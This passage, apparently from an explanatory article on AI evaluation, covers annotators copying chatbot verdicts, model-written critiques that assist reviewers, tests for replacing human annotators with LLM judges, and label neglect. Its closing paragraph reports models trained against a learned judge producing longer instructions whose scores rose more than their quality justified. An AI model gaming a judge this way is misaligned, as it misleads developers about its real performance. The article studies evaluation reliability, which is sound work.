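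Cox's interviews can't show how common the practice is, but even a little of it can undermine a vote. If two of three annotators copy the same chatbot's verdict, that verdict is always the majority verdict, whatever the third annotator thinks. If the chatbot is exactly as accurate as the annotators in the table above, the majority's flags will be right 47% of the time instead of 84%, even though no individual label has become less accurate.

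The usual statistics won't reveal the problem, because agreement will rise and a method that estimates skill from the labels may rate the two copied sets as the most reliable. Repeating pairs may not help either, since a chatbot will probably give similar answers each time. Planted errors are more useful, especially ones that the popular chatbots are known to miss.

If the chatbot is the model under evaluation, or a closely related model, it may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The developer then gets the model's assessment of its own responses instead of the human judgment it paid for.

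Other bad labels have nothing to do with AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Random choices mostly weaken the signal, but deliberately picking the worst response biases the labels toward bad responses. The formula in *REALM* allows for random guessing but has no value of β for someone who reliably chooses the wrong answer.

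### Showing annotators a model's criticisms

Annotators can also use AI openly, by checking possible failures that a model points out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries. Those who saw a model's criticisms reported about 50% more flaws. When the summary's writer had tried to mislead readers, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

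The model's criticisms could help annotators notice omissions, which are otherwise easy to miss. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

Most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the model. They used about as many of its criticisms as unassisted people found flaws, so they must have added only about half as many of their own. They would presumably have thought of some of the model's criticisms anyway, but people may also search less carefully once they have a list in front of them.

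OpenAI later tried the same idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, caught many more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and to some of them not knowing the software libraries involved.

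The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer criticisms were more likely to include invented or trivial problems. When contractors edited the critic's draft, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

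All the code in these tests had known bugs, so the results give little evidence of how often an assisted reviewer would wrongly flag sound code. False alarms matter a lot when failures are rare. For example, criticisms might raise an annotator's catch rate from 40% to 60% but also raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. If 100 of 1,000 responses fail, the annotator will flag 60 real failures and 90 sound responses, up from 40 and 45. The share of flags that are correct will fall from 47% to 40%, even though the annotator catches 20 more failures.

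More recent work suggests that criticisms help most when they come with evidence, as they did for the specialists in Huang and colleagues' 2026 study. An annotator who can read the source can also reject a bad objection more easily.

Showing annotators the same model-written criticisms makes their labels less independent. Developers can limit this by having annotators record a judgement both before and after they see the criticisms. If the batch includes responses known to be sound, the changes in judgement on those responses show how many false alarms the criticisms caused.

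### Replacing annotators with language models

A developer may prefer to replace the annotators with language models, which are much cheaper. Kasner and colleagues estimated that having crowdworkers highlight errors in 1,000 short texts cost about $500, compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' highlights correct, slightly more than the crowdworkers' 45.3%. The comparison is rough because the models' figure also covers a second task, finding propaganda in news articles, which the crowdworkers didn't do.

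The models' correct highlights often covered different text from the human ones, with an overlap of only 51% even when the category didn't have to match. People and models together may therefore catch more errors than either would alone.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a model is good enough to replace people. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then follows these steps:

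1. Leave out one person, and compare how well that person and the model each match the others on every item.
2. Calculate how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. The model beats that person if its own figure is still significantly higher.
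4. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model matches the other annotators better than Ana does on 20 of 100 items, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model scores 85% and Ana scores 80%. With an allowance of 10 points, the model has to beat 70%, and it does so by a statistically significant margin.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting techniques, and at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The models had many chances to pass on each dataset, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

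*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, doesn't need the same people to label every item. It randomly replaces one human label per item with the model's, then checks whether alpha falls too far. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by at most a tenth, so a human alpha of 0.60, for example, may fall to 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tested, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one kind of failure may not pass on another.

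Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2. Below that, the annotators' judgments have too little in common for a model to match. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice reached 0.2 on only one of their eight factors.

Both tests measure how well a model's labels match the annotators' labels, not whether those labels are correct. If most annotators miss confident falsehoods, a model that catches them may fail the tests, while one that also misses them may pass. For failures that someone can verify, developers should also check the model's and the annotators' labels against confirmed answers.

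A model can also detect something well but describe it poorly. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) had annotators judge whether an experimental change had corrected an Italian language model's false answers. At first, one of the two annotators was a language model. In 50 judgements, it used only three of the five labels and never chose "degraded" or "already correct". A person then replaced the model. Of the two people who made the final judgements, one used four labels and the other used all five.

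After the replacement, kappa on the five labels rose from 0.42 to 0.54, though one passage of the paper gives 0.45. On the simpler question of whether the answer had been corrected, kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.68. So the model had agreed with a person about corrections slightly more than a second person did, but it missed finer distinctions. With only 50 judgements, either change could be due to chance. The wording may also have contributed, because annotators sometimes misunderstood "no regression", the original name for "already correct". The experiment's main result, 11 corrected answers out of 25, stayed the same.

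Developers can check whether a model neglects certain labels by comparing how often the model and a person use each one. Overall agreement between them can be high even when the model neglects rare labels.

An LLM judge that is reliable at first may become less so once developers train another model to score well with it. Chang and colleagues' best judge, GPT-5, matched the annotators' majority verdict on 83.0% of the instructions, about as often as individual annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then trained a smaller judge on GPT-5's verdicts and used it to reward other models for writing good instructions. Without an added reward for keeping to the reference length, the instructions became as much as 34% to 53% longer, and their scores rose far more than their quality seemed to justify. Developers who train a model this way should have people label a fresh sample of its responses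 afterwards, because the judge's earlier agreement with people was measured on responses that weren't optimized for its scores.
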